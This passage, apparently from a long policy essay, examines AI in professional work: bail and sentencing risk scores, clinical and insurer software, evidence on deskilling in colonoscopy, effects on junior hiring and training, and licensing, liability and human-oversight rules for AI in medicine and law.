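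In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson studied how judges respond to such scores, using more than a million criminal cases from Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions. Under the law, judges had to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, unless the judge gave a reason not to. Judges changed how they set bail, but released only slightly more people and gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose a little. The simulation of replacing bail judges with software had shown far larger benefits, but it assumed that the software's decisions would be final.

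Leniency toward young defendants may explain some of judges' overrides better than the stubbornness that Kentucky's experience might suggest. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson's study with Jennifer Doleac, examines sentencing in Virginia, which gave judges risk scores so that they could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges did give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges went easy on young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more.

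Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. This leniency would be a mistake if reoffending were all that mattered. But the judges were pursuing a goal that the score left out, so researchers who count every such decision as a bad prediction will exaggerate how badly judges predict.

Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that some professional judgment can't be put into a formula without destroying it. The example is an oncologist who learns what "quality of life" means to a patient only by talking with her. That may be true of the oncologist, but it doesn't explain why Virginia's judges disagreed with the score. The state could easily have taken points off for youth. The judges disagreed because somebody had chosen a different goal for the score, which is a simpler problem that a legislature can fix.

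### Whose target is it?

The obvious objection to all this software is that it serves whoever sets the target.

| | Who set the target | Could the professional see and contest the reasons? | What did an override cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Consult** | Penda's clinical staff | Yes, during the visit | A worse ranking in the first study, nothing in the trial |
| **Houston's scores** | The school district | No | Teachers couldn't override them |
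| **nH Predict, as alleged** | The insurer | Mostly not | Possible discipline for staff, an appeal for patients |
| **WISeR** | The federal government | Only if the letter arrived and gave reasons | Delay and paperwork |
| **Chinese warnings** | Senior courts | They could see the similar cases | Perhaps an explanation to a superior |
| **American risk scores** | State officials and suppliers | Partly | At most, a stated reason |

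The objection is correct but incomplete, because professionals set targets too. The pain specialist has a budget of his own, and without a reviewer it is the only one considered. Saving money is also a reasonable goal, since money Medicare spends on a useless injection can't pay for somebody's cancer treatment. The problem arises when a supervisor can save money by being wrong. False alarms wasted the time of Penda's clinicians and brought Penda no obvious benefit, so it had good reason to adjust the software until the alerts were worth reading. But an insurer that wrongly ends a patient's rehabilitation saves money unless she appeals.

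Medicare could change this without giving up review. It reimburses the regional contractors that normally process its claims for the cost of their reviews, whatever the outcome. WISeR could pay its companies the same way and add a bonus for decisions that independent doctors later judged correct, including approvals. A company would then have no reason to prefer a refusal, and could still use AI to find unnecessary injections.

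A professional also needs to see the reasons while she can still act on them. AI Consult's first designers tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but found that this was too late, because the clinician had already explained her plan and felt awkward taking it back. A Houston teacher got her score after the school year was over, and even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't have shown her what to change in her teaching.

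The evidence on doctors' own software and on insurers' software reached the public in very different ways, so it would be hasty to conclude from these cases that the first works and the second harms people. Much of the evidence on Houston, nH Predict and WISeR comes from lawsuits and news investigations, which usually start because something has gone wrong. An insurer whose software approved care faster would not be sued for it. OpenAI paid for the first Penda study, took part in the analysis and announced the fall in errors itself. If it had found no improvement, it would have had less reason to publish.

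The second Penda trial is more trustworthy partly because the researchers published a main result that disappointed its backers by showing no clear benefit. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis. No insurer has published a comparable trial of software that refuses care. Medicare could require one before it extends WISeR to more states. It could introduce the reviews in randomly chosen counties first and measure patients' pain six months later.

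## What happens to human skill and training

AI Consult may stop a clinical officer in Nairobi from making a mistake, but if she comes to rely on it, she may do worse when the clinic's internet connection fails. Critics of professional AI worry that practising professionals may lose skills they no longer use (deskilling), and that beginners who have AI from their first day may never acquire those skills. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that medical educators now call the second problem never-skilling.

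Both losses matter because AI depends on human experts. Utah needs doctors to identify unsafe renewals by Doctronic, and a doctor who has always relied on such software may miss them. Doctors also have to treat the first patients with a new disease, before AI has any records to learn from. The quality of those records will depend on the doctors who make them, a concern that Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau raised in an article on malpractice law.

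One source of expert data has already almost disappeared. Programmers used to answer one another's questions on the forum Stack Overflow, and their answers helped train the first large language models. Catrinescu reports that the forum received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT, but it sped up once people could ask a model instead. AI companies can partly replace this data because they can test code by running it, but nobody can test a cancer treatment that quickly.

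### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 for a trial in which it was switched on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked only at examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

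If the cause was lost skill, then in about six of every 100 patients, the doctors missed an adenoma they would once have found. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as would happen if those rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues add that the study didn't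 report how long doctors spent looking.

Another figure in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors who are used to it do worse on the days without it. That could be right, but a simpler explanation also fits: the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, so doctors would have found fewer with or without AI.

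A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when the AI is permanently removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
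|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did not improve with the AI, and they did not clearly get worse after it was removed. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, and afterwards their results were about the same as at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the doctors. But they were still learning during the study, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything between a fall to about 23 percent and a rise to about 31 percent, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible.

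The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. A driver with a reversing camera may look over her shoulder less often without forgetting how, and will probably start again if the camera breaks. If the Polish doctors had only become less watchful, a hospital could use reminders or longer AI-free periods and wouldn't need to retrain them.

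The Norwegian paper also discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. That is too little evidence to show whether AI deskills doctors.

### People who stop saying "I don't know"

A professional also needs to recognise when she doesn't know enough, so that she can order a test or ask a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants faced six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

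In the last experiment, people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI and 1 percent of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments without money at stake, people with AI answered about 9 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 28 percent for people without it. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100, and people without it rated theirs at 30. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people with AI more careful, but in the last experiment they still declined only 7 percent of the time.

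The rigged questions exaggerate how much accuracy people lose. Newer models answered most of them correctly, and following good advice is sensible. Film trivia also has little in common with medicine, where a doctor has training and a reputation to protect. The more worrying result is that people stopped declining to answer. In the economists' hierarchy, a hard case reaches the expert only if a worker admits that he can't solve it. Catrinescu adds that deferring to advice that is usually right can be reasonable in each case and still deprive a beginner of the practice she needs to become an expert.

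### Junior hiring and the radiologists who were supposed to disappear

Beginners can learn on the job only if someone hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment of young people in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more.

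The employment gap for young workers was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which suggests that AI is part of the cause. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. But they warn in their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

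Employers also differ on entry-level hiring. Catrinescu reports that entry-level job advertisements on the website Indeed were 7.5 percent lower in May 2026 than a year before, while senior ones were 14.7 percent higher. But IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to make sure it has senior staff later.

Radiology shows how wrong a forecast about a whole profession can be. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 training posts in radiology and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55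 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton may turn out to be right about the direction. MASAI has since shown that AI can nearly halve the number of readings in breast screening. But many of the tools that hospitals had bought by 2025 looked for one or two conditions each, and radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients. The timing mattered a great deal because training takes so long. An American who started medical school in 2016 could have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025. If students had taken Hinton's advice, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists when they were already struggling to fill posts.

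### How juniors pay for their training

Training is expensive, and a newly trained lawyer can take her skills to a rival firm. Law firms train people anyway because trainees bring in revenue while they learn. A firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, according to Luis Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The AI Becker problem*. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the associate's training.

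Garicano and Rayo model this in *Training in the Age of AI*. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, the model assumes that a trainee can't afford to pay for her training up front and that nobody can rely on her promise to pay later. So she pays by working for less than the value of what she produces, and her employer has a reason to spread the training out.

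A simplified version shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose the trainee earns almost nothing until she is fully trained, but can leave at any time and earn whatever her knowledge is worth. She will stay only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving. At an interest rate r, an expert's income that starts in t years is worth e^(−rt) times as much as one that starts today. With t years to go, the firm therefore can't let her know more than that fraction of what an expert knows. If the training lasts T years, she has to start at e^(−rT) of the expert's level. The value of her work to the firm, discounted to her first day, is

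T × e^(−rT)

years of an expert's output. A longer programme gives the firm more years of cheap work, but it has to hold her at a lower level for longer. The best length is 1/r, which is ten years at 10 percent interest. She then starts at 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expert's level.

In this example, AI changes nothing if it produces less than 37 percent of what an expert does. If it produces more, the firm has to start the trainee at the AI's level, because she can't sell work below that level.

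| AI's output, compared with an expert's | Length of training | Firm's gain, in years of an expert's output |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37% | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.8 |
| 95% | 6 months | 0.5 |

If the partners lose the equivalent of two years' output by supervising her, the firm will still train her when the AI is at 50 percent but not when it is at 80 percent. The table also counts everything she produces as a gain. If clients won't pay much for work that AI does nearly as well, the firm will stop training people sooner.

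But AI can also make experts more productive. Suppose AI produces 80 percent as much as an expert working alone, and an expert who uses it produces three times as much as before. The expert's output is then 3.75 times the AI's, and ten years of training pays again. More generally, *Training in the Age of AI* shows that a career remains at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.7) times as much as a novice who can only just outperform the AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter and may collapse.

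Rayo told Kellogg Insight that trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, or that governments could offer grants and loans. He would prefer universities to teach students enough that they are immediately more useful than AI alone. That would help the law firm but move the cost of early training to students and taxpayers.

Catrinescu's model has a different timetable, in which junior jobs reach their low point in 2027. AI then starts to take over senior work, and firms give that work to cheaper juniors who use AI. By 2035 juniors make up 66 percent of the staff, compared with 58 percent before AI. But they may never become experts, because only the hardest tasks are left to practise on without AI. A firm that wanted future seniors would have to give beginners some of those tasks and accept that they would do them badly at first. The dates depend on an assumed rate of adoption,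 but it is easy to check whether junior jobs recover after 2027.

### Experts as a shared resource

In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) argues that a firm can skip training and hire experienced people as needed, but only as long as other firms keep training. He compares a profession's experts to a common pasture, which each farmer has a reason to overgraze.

Suppose it costs a law firm £100,000 to train an associate, her routine work brings in £40,000, and once trained she is worth £150,000 to whichever firm employs her. If she has an even chance of staying, her firm can expect £75,000 from a net cost of £60,000, so it trains her. If AI takes over the routine work, the net cost rises to £100,000, so the firm doesn't train her. Training her would still have gained the profession £50,000.

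Lovett points out that firms hired juniors to get junior work done, and maintained the supply of experts only as a by-product. The damage would also be slow to appear, since firms that cut junior posts in 2023 can keep hiring people who trained years earlier. He expects the shortage to show between about 2030 and 2045.

The pasture is an imperfect comparison, because hiring an expert doesn't use her up. If experts became scarce, their pay would rise, and more people might borrow to train. Governments can also subsidize training, as the American government does by paying hospitals to train doctors. Lovett expects less trouble in medicine, where regulators require supervised practice, than in software or financial analysis. He presents the shortage as a prediction that could prove false, and says that most professions are still healthy.

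### Four replies

Some skills may be safe to lose. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematics. A doctor who always has AI may not need to find every polyp without it, just as few engineers need to do long division. But automation can also weaken the skills people need when it fails. Research on airline pilots found that they still remembered how to fly by hand but got worse at working out what had gone wrong and what to do next. A hospital should therefore worry more about doctors who can no longer tell when the AI is wrong than about those who have become slower at routine work.

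AI can also teach, if it makes the learner do the work. Bastani and colleagues, whose trial Catrinescu describes, gave nearly a thousand high-school students either ordinary access to an AI model, a version that withheld solutions and prompted them to work for themselves, or no AI. Ordinary access raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered scores by 17 percent on a later exam taken without AI. The restricted version raised practice scores by 127 percent and didn't harm exam results. It didn't improve them either, so the trial doesn't show that AI teaches better than practice alone.

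Some evidence from medicine suggests that training with AI has lasting benefits. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better afterwards, but it covered only six doctors. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) proposes that human mentors stay in charge of apprenticeships and use AI to build a novice's judgment. For a trainee radiologist, that could mean writing down her own reading of a scan before she sees the AI's.

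Simulation might replace much routine practice. In two weeks, a trainee could read 500 old mammograms with known biopsy results and find out after each one whether she was right. On the ward, she might wait months for that feedback or never get it. But simulation doesn't bring in the patient fees that used to pay for her training, and old cases can't prepare her for a new disease.

The most far-reaching reply is that sufficiently reliable AI would need few human checkers. Suppose one scan in 10,000 contains an AI mistake that an expert could catch. A radiologist who checked 50 scans a day would encounter one about every 200 working days, and could hardly stay alert for it. A small group of specialists examining samples and unusual cases would be better. Lovett accepts that if AI became fully reliable on its own, the problem would be lost jobs rather than lost expertise.

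But somebody has to check that the AI is that reliable. Reviewers would have to check about 30,000 scans without finding a single mistake to be reasonably confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000, and they would have to start again after a major change in the software or the patients. This takes little expert judgment when biopsies or other later results show whether the AI was right, but it takes good lawyers or doctors when their opinion is the only test. A profession could still be much smaller than it is now, as long as it kept training enough experts to do this checking.

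### What data would decide

Researchers could randomly assign practising endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it after a week, three months and a year. The gap between the groups should persist if doctors have lost skill, but soon close if they have only become less watchful. To detect a fall as large as the one seen in Poland, the trial would need at least 800 examinations in each group, and more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

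For beginners, a medical school could randomly assign trainees to use AI from the start, to see its answer only after committing to their own, or to train without it. The school would need to test them years later, including on cases where the AI was wrong. If trainees who had AI from the start caught as many of its mistakes as those who trained without it, never-skilling would be much less of a worry.

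The hiring figures count jobs, not skills, so they can't answer Lovett's question. Professional bodies could count how many people qualify as specialists each year and give them the same unaided test as people who qualified before 2022. A smaller group with equally good scores might be enough for a profession that needs fewer people, but a group of the same size with much worse scores would be more dangerous, because its members would be licensed to check AI without being able to do it.

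## Licences, liability and professional self-government

In most of the United States, an AI could not lawfully prescribe drugs on its own, even if it outperformed every doctor in a trial. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, and Perrone reports that these laws have underpinned American medicine for more than a century. A company that wants its software to replace a professional therefore needs a new law or an exemption from existing law. If the company keeps a professional to check the software, that person must take responsibility for mistakes she may not have had time to find.

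### Who may practise

American states license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Software that prescribes resembles both a practitioner and a device. Doctronic's executives consider its prescription renewals part of medical practice, which would leave their regulation to the states. Some experts think Doctronic's software also needs the FDA's permission. The agency said in July 2026 that it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

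In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that the agency would consider how independently a tool works and how it might go wrong, and would focus most on tools that take clinical action. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering assessing such software much as examiners assess doctors. The discussion paper is not binding, and in December it was still too early to know which rules would follow.

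A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, would let AI count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared the software. The bill alone would therefore not put an AI prescriber in any clinic. It doesn't specify which drugs the AI could prescribe or whether a doctor would have to review its prescriptions. Stephan Fihn, a doctor at the University of Washington, objected in ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) that some of those drugs are very risky. A similar bill from 2023 never left committee, and Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, lists no progress on this one since its referral to a House committee. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Schweikert, proposed the same change for the military health system alone in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026).

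Limits on legal advice vary more between countries. American states forbid people without a licence to practise law, and courts generally count advice about one person's circumstances as practice, but not a general guide or a blank form. England reserves only certain activities for authorised people, such as conducting litigation and speaking in most courts. Almost anyone can give legal advice there, except in areas such as immigration. An English app can therefore advise the tenant whose landlord has offered her £4,000 on whether to accept, though an American state might treat the same advice as unlicensed practice. Garfield needed authorisation in England because it goes beyond advice and prepares court claims.

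Several states have passed laws that specifically restrict AI therapy. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, after Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025. Tennessee forbids companies to present AI as a qualified mental health professional, so a chatbot that offers comfort without claiming to be a therapist may still be legal there. Nevada's law is much stricter. According to Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, therapists there may use AI for administrative work but not in direct patient care, even to assist them. The ban applies however well the software works, so it would cover software that had done better than therapists in a trial.

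The laws on health insurance are narrower and easier to defend. They mostly restrict AI that refuses care, not AI that approves it, which makes sense because a mistaken refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. According to the National Law Review, Georgia's law bars AI from issuing a refusal until a qualified person has reviewed the case with a clinical peer. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that Maryland's law requires insurers' software to consider the patient's own medical history and lets the state audit that software.

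These state laws have a large gap, however, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating coverage decisions by Medicare Advantage plans and most employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds. The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict would therefore have gained little from a state ban. A House bill might help people in employer plans. Skeete explains in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* that the bill would require a licensed professional to evaluate the patient independently, without presuming that the AI was right.

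| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Only licensed people may prescribe** | In force, with waivers for AI in some states |
| **Healthy Technology Act** | In a House committee |
| **State licences for AI medical services** | Bills introduced in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere |
| **Limits on AI therapy** | In force in six of the seven states above; Rhode Island's starts in January 2027 |
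| **Limits on AI insurance refusals** | Six states had earlier laws; those of Washington, Iowa and Alabama took effect in 2026; Colorado, Georgia and Utah follow in January 2027 and Illinois in 2028 |

The insurance dates come from RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Utah restricts AI that refuses care, but its sandbox lets AI renew prescriptions. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. A sandbox suits a state that doesn't yet know what permanent rule it wants, but the exemption is temporary and covers only the company that applied for it.

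### Who pays for a wrong prescription

Suppose the woman on lisinopril has developed kidney disease without knowing it. Her clinic's software renews the drug without requesting a new blood test, and a doctor approves the renewal. Two months later the potassium in her blood is so high that her heartbeat becomes dangerously irregular, and she spends a week in hospital. To win a negligence case, she has to prove that somebody owed her a duty of care and failed to meet the standard of care, and that the failure injured her.

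The doctor is the easiest to sue. She owed the patient a duty, and another doctor can testify that a competent colleague would have checked the date of the last test. The clinic usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. It may also have been negligent, for example if it bought software that nobody had tested on patients like this one. But if only the software was at fault, the rule that employers answer for their employees fits badly. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that AI systems are products, not employees, and that distant companies design and control them.

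The developer may be the hardest of the three to hold responsible. Under strict product liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness, only that a defect injured her, but American courts haven't settled whether software like this is a product or a service. It is also unclear whether a wrong answer shows a defect, since even a well-designed system might be wrong 2 times in 100. The developer can also argue that it instructed doctors to check the system's answers. In the European Union, a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, but a patient there must still show that it was defective.

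She may struggle to prove any of this if nobody kept a record of the data the software received. Berz argues that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information under its control, which would give clinics and developers a good reason to keep logs. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that many US states introduced bills on liability for harm from AI, but none passed in the first half of 2026.

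The doctor may be held responsible for a prescription even if she could not have checked it. Suppose her clinic sends her 300 renewals a day and a proper check takes four minutes. In an eight-hour day she can check 120, so she approves the other 180 unread. If 2 percent of renewals are unsafe, she approves three or four unsafe ones unread every day. A court will probably compare her with a competent doctor who looked at the record, and her workload is a weak excuse because she could have refused to sign.

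Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), call a doctor in this position a "crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb a crash. The clinic chose the workload and the developer determined the error rate, but the doctor bears the consequences. Utah has promised not to discipline doctors whose names appear on Doctronic's renewals, which protects their licences, but patients can still sue.

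Lawyers have the same problem. In *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (Legal Futures, 2026), the futurologist Rocky Scopelliti describes a lawyer who receives an AI's analysis citing dozens of authorities. If she reconstructs the reasoning, she loses much of the time the AI saved. If she only checks that the cases exist, her signature shows that she approved the work but not that she thought it through. English disciplinary authorities have started to punish the more obvious failures. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal recently struck off a foreign lawyer who had used false AI-generated citations in his own defence.

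A fairer rule would make the clinic pay when it sets a workload too heavy for anyone to check, and the developer pay when its software makes more mistakes than advertised. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* also argues that current rules focus too much on clinicians and do too little to encourage safe use or innovation. Even ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies, has asked the FDA to hold manufacturers accountable, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

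### How negligence law could push doctors out

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry about what happens when an AI usually beats human specialists at a diagnostic task performed away from the patient, such as reading scans. They predict that negligence law will first require doctors to use the AI, then make overruling it risky, and finally help remove the human judgment from which the AI learned.

Their case for a duty to use AI begins with a tugboat. In 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* sailed without a working radio, missed a storm warning and lost a coal barge that it was towing. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners negligent anyway, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. He later suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

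B < P × L

Suppose an AI reading costs $10 a scan and finds one more treatable cancer in every 1,000 scans, and that missing such a cancer does $500,000 of harm. The expected benefit is $500 a scan. Even if false alarms raise the cost to $50 a scan, a hospital that refused to pay for it would look negligent.

Medicine used to be exempt from this reasoning, because doctors could defend themselves by showing that they had done what other doctors did. Froomkin and colleagues report that by 2009 almost half of American states had replaced that test with one of reasonable care. Courts have sometimes moved fast, as when they required X-rays for suspected fractures. AI could spread even faster, because a hospital can send scans to a computer anywhere and needs no new machine.

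Current law supports this prediction only in part. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for omitting a cheap glaucoma test that their profession did not consider necessary for younger patients, but no other court followed the ruling directly. The trend still supports Froomkin and colleagues' prediction. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a summary of medical malpractice law that gives professional custom less weight. English law protects doctors more. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, and under *Bolitho* (1997) that opinion must also withstand logical scrutiny. Berz concludes that better statistics alone do not create a duty to use AI in England. She thinks a duty should arise only when health institutions have endorsed a tool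 and doctors have enough information to judge when to rely on it.

Waiting for endorsement may deprive patients of a better diagnosis. But courts have also acted too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined that hope, yet juries continued to find against doctors who had not used it properly.

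The next prediction is that doctors will be afraid to overrule the AI. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the AI has given the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about a patient. She should overrule it. But if she does and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the AI, the better diagnostician, had the right answer. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, she can say that she met the standard of care. She therefore has a legal reason to give the answer she thinks is probably wrong. Only a blatant error by the AI would clearly oblige her to step in.

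Some evidence supports this fear. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had about 2,000 Americans judge doctors as jurors would. Doctors reduced their risk of liability by following an AI's advice to provide standard care, but got no similar protection from rejecting its advice to provide unusual care. The participants read short descriptions and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, whereas in a real case a doctor could explain what she had noticed that the AI had not.

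Human review then becomes hard to justify financially. A hospital that pays for the AI and the same number of doctors has only added a cost, so it gives each doctor more cases to review. The reviews get shorter and catch fewer errors. Once the AI does as well alone as with a doctor, the hospital has a reason to remove the doctor, and negligence law no longer gives it a reason to keep her. Owens describes a JAMA opinion piece, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, that welcomes much of this. It argues that AI could be ready to work alone on some medical tasks by 2030 and that keeping humans involved may make results worse.

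Licensing law currently blocks this step in most places, even if negligence law encourages it. Froomkin and colleagues wrote mainly about malpractice and gave little weight to this obstacle. But a doctor who signs 300 renewals a day still satisfies a licence requirement, so the requirement can keep her employed without ensuring that she exercises judgment.

Froomkin and colleagues' final worry is what they call a diagnostic monoculture. Suppose an AI regularly mistakes a rare lung disease for a common one, and doctors treat every patient for the common one. The records then contain only the common diagnosis, and a new model trained on them will repeat the mistake. A commentator at Equitable Growth objected that humans will remain involved because they judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. That objection holds only if hospitals keep paying them to do so. The danger is much smaller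 where a biopsy or a patient's survival can expose the error than for conditions such as sepsis, where doctors' opinions partly define who is ill. Negligence law has no general rule requiring a hospital to keep producing human diagnoses for future models to learn from.

Froomkin and colleagues considered excusing doctors for overruling AI unless they were grossly negligent. They feared that doctors would then overrule it too often and harm patients it had diagnosed correctly. They preferred to define the standard of care as AI plus "meaningful" review by a doctor, and admitted that this would be expensive and might put care out of some people's reach. Another weakness is that courts would work out what "meaningful" means one lawsuit at a time, after patients had been hurt, and meanwhile doctors would still be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A limit on how many cases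 one doctor may approve in a day would protect doctors sooner.

### Whether rules requiring a human work

Governments often require human oversight without showing that it catches mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be allowed to depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software and blame the staff who use it.

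Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm was appropriate at all, and produce evidence that its form of oversight worked, before a public review decided whether to allow the algorithm's use. This is a better rule than requiring a signature, but it might delay useful software. Green's survey also covers governments, while most doctors and lawyers work for private organisations.

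Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more detailed than many of the rules Green criticised. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

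However, being aware of automation bias does not cure it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The article does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to start in August 2026 for uses such as helping judges apply the law, and in August 2027 for AI in products with their own safety rules, which then included medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

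Regulators could use the delay to ask for evidence that a doctor's review catches errors. Airports already test security staff by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A clinic could likewise add 20 unsafe prescription renewals a month to a doctor's queue, and withdraw any she approved before they reached a pharmacy. Stopping 18 would show that her review was worth paying for, while stopping only four would show that the clinic needed to give each doctor fewer cases or use a different safeguard. The results would also help establish who was liable if a patient were harmed.

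### Who should set the standards

Doctors' organisations want to lead these decisions themselves. In August 2026, the American Medical Association published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* with the Digital Medicine Society. The framework gives doctors five lasting responsibilities: to preserve trust through human connection, exercise clinical judgment, lead changes in medical practice, oversee the responsible use of technology, and advance the profession by training its next generation. It accepts that some work will move to other staff, patients or technology, and states that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

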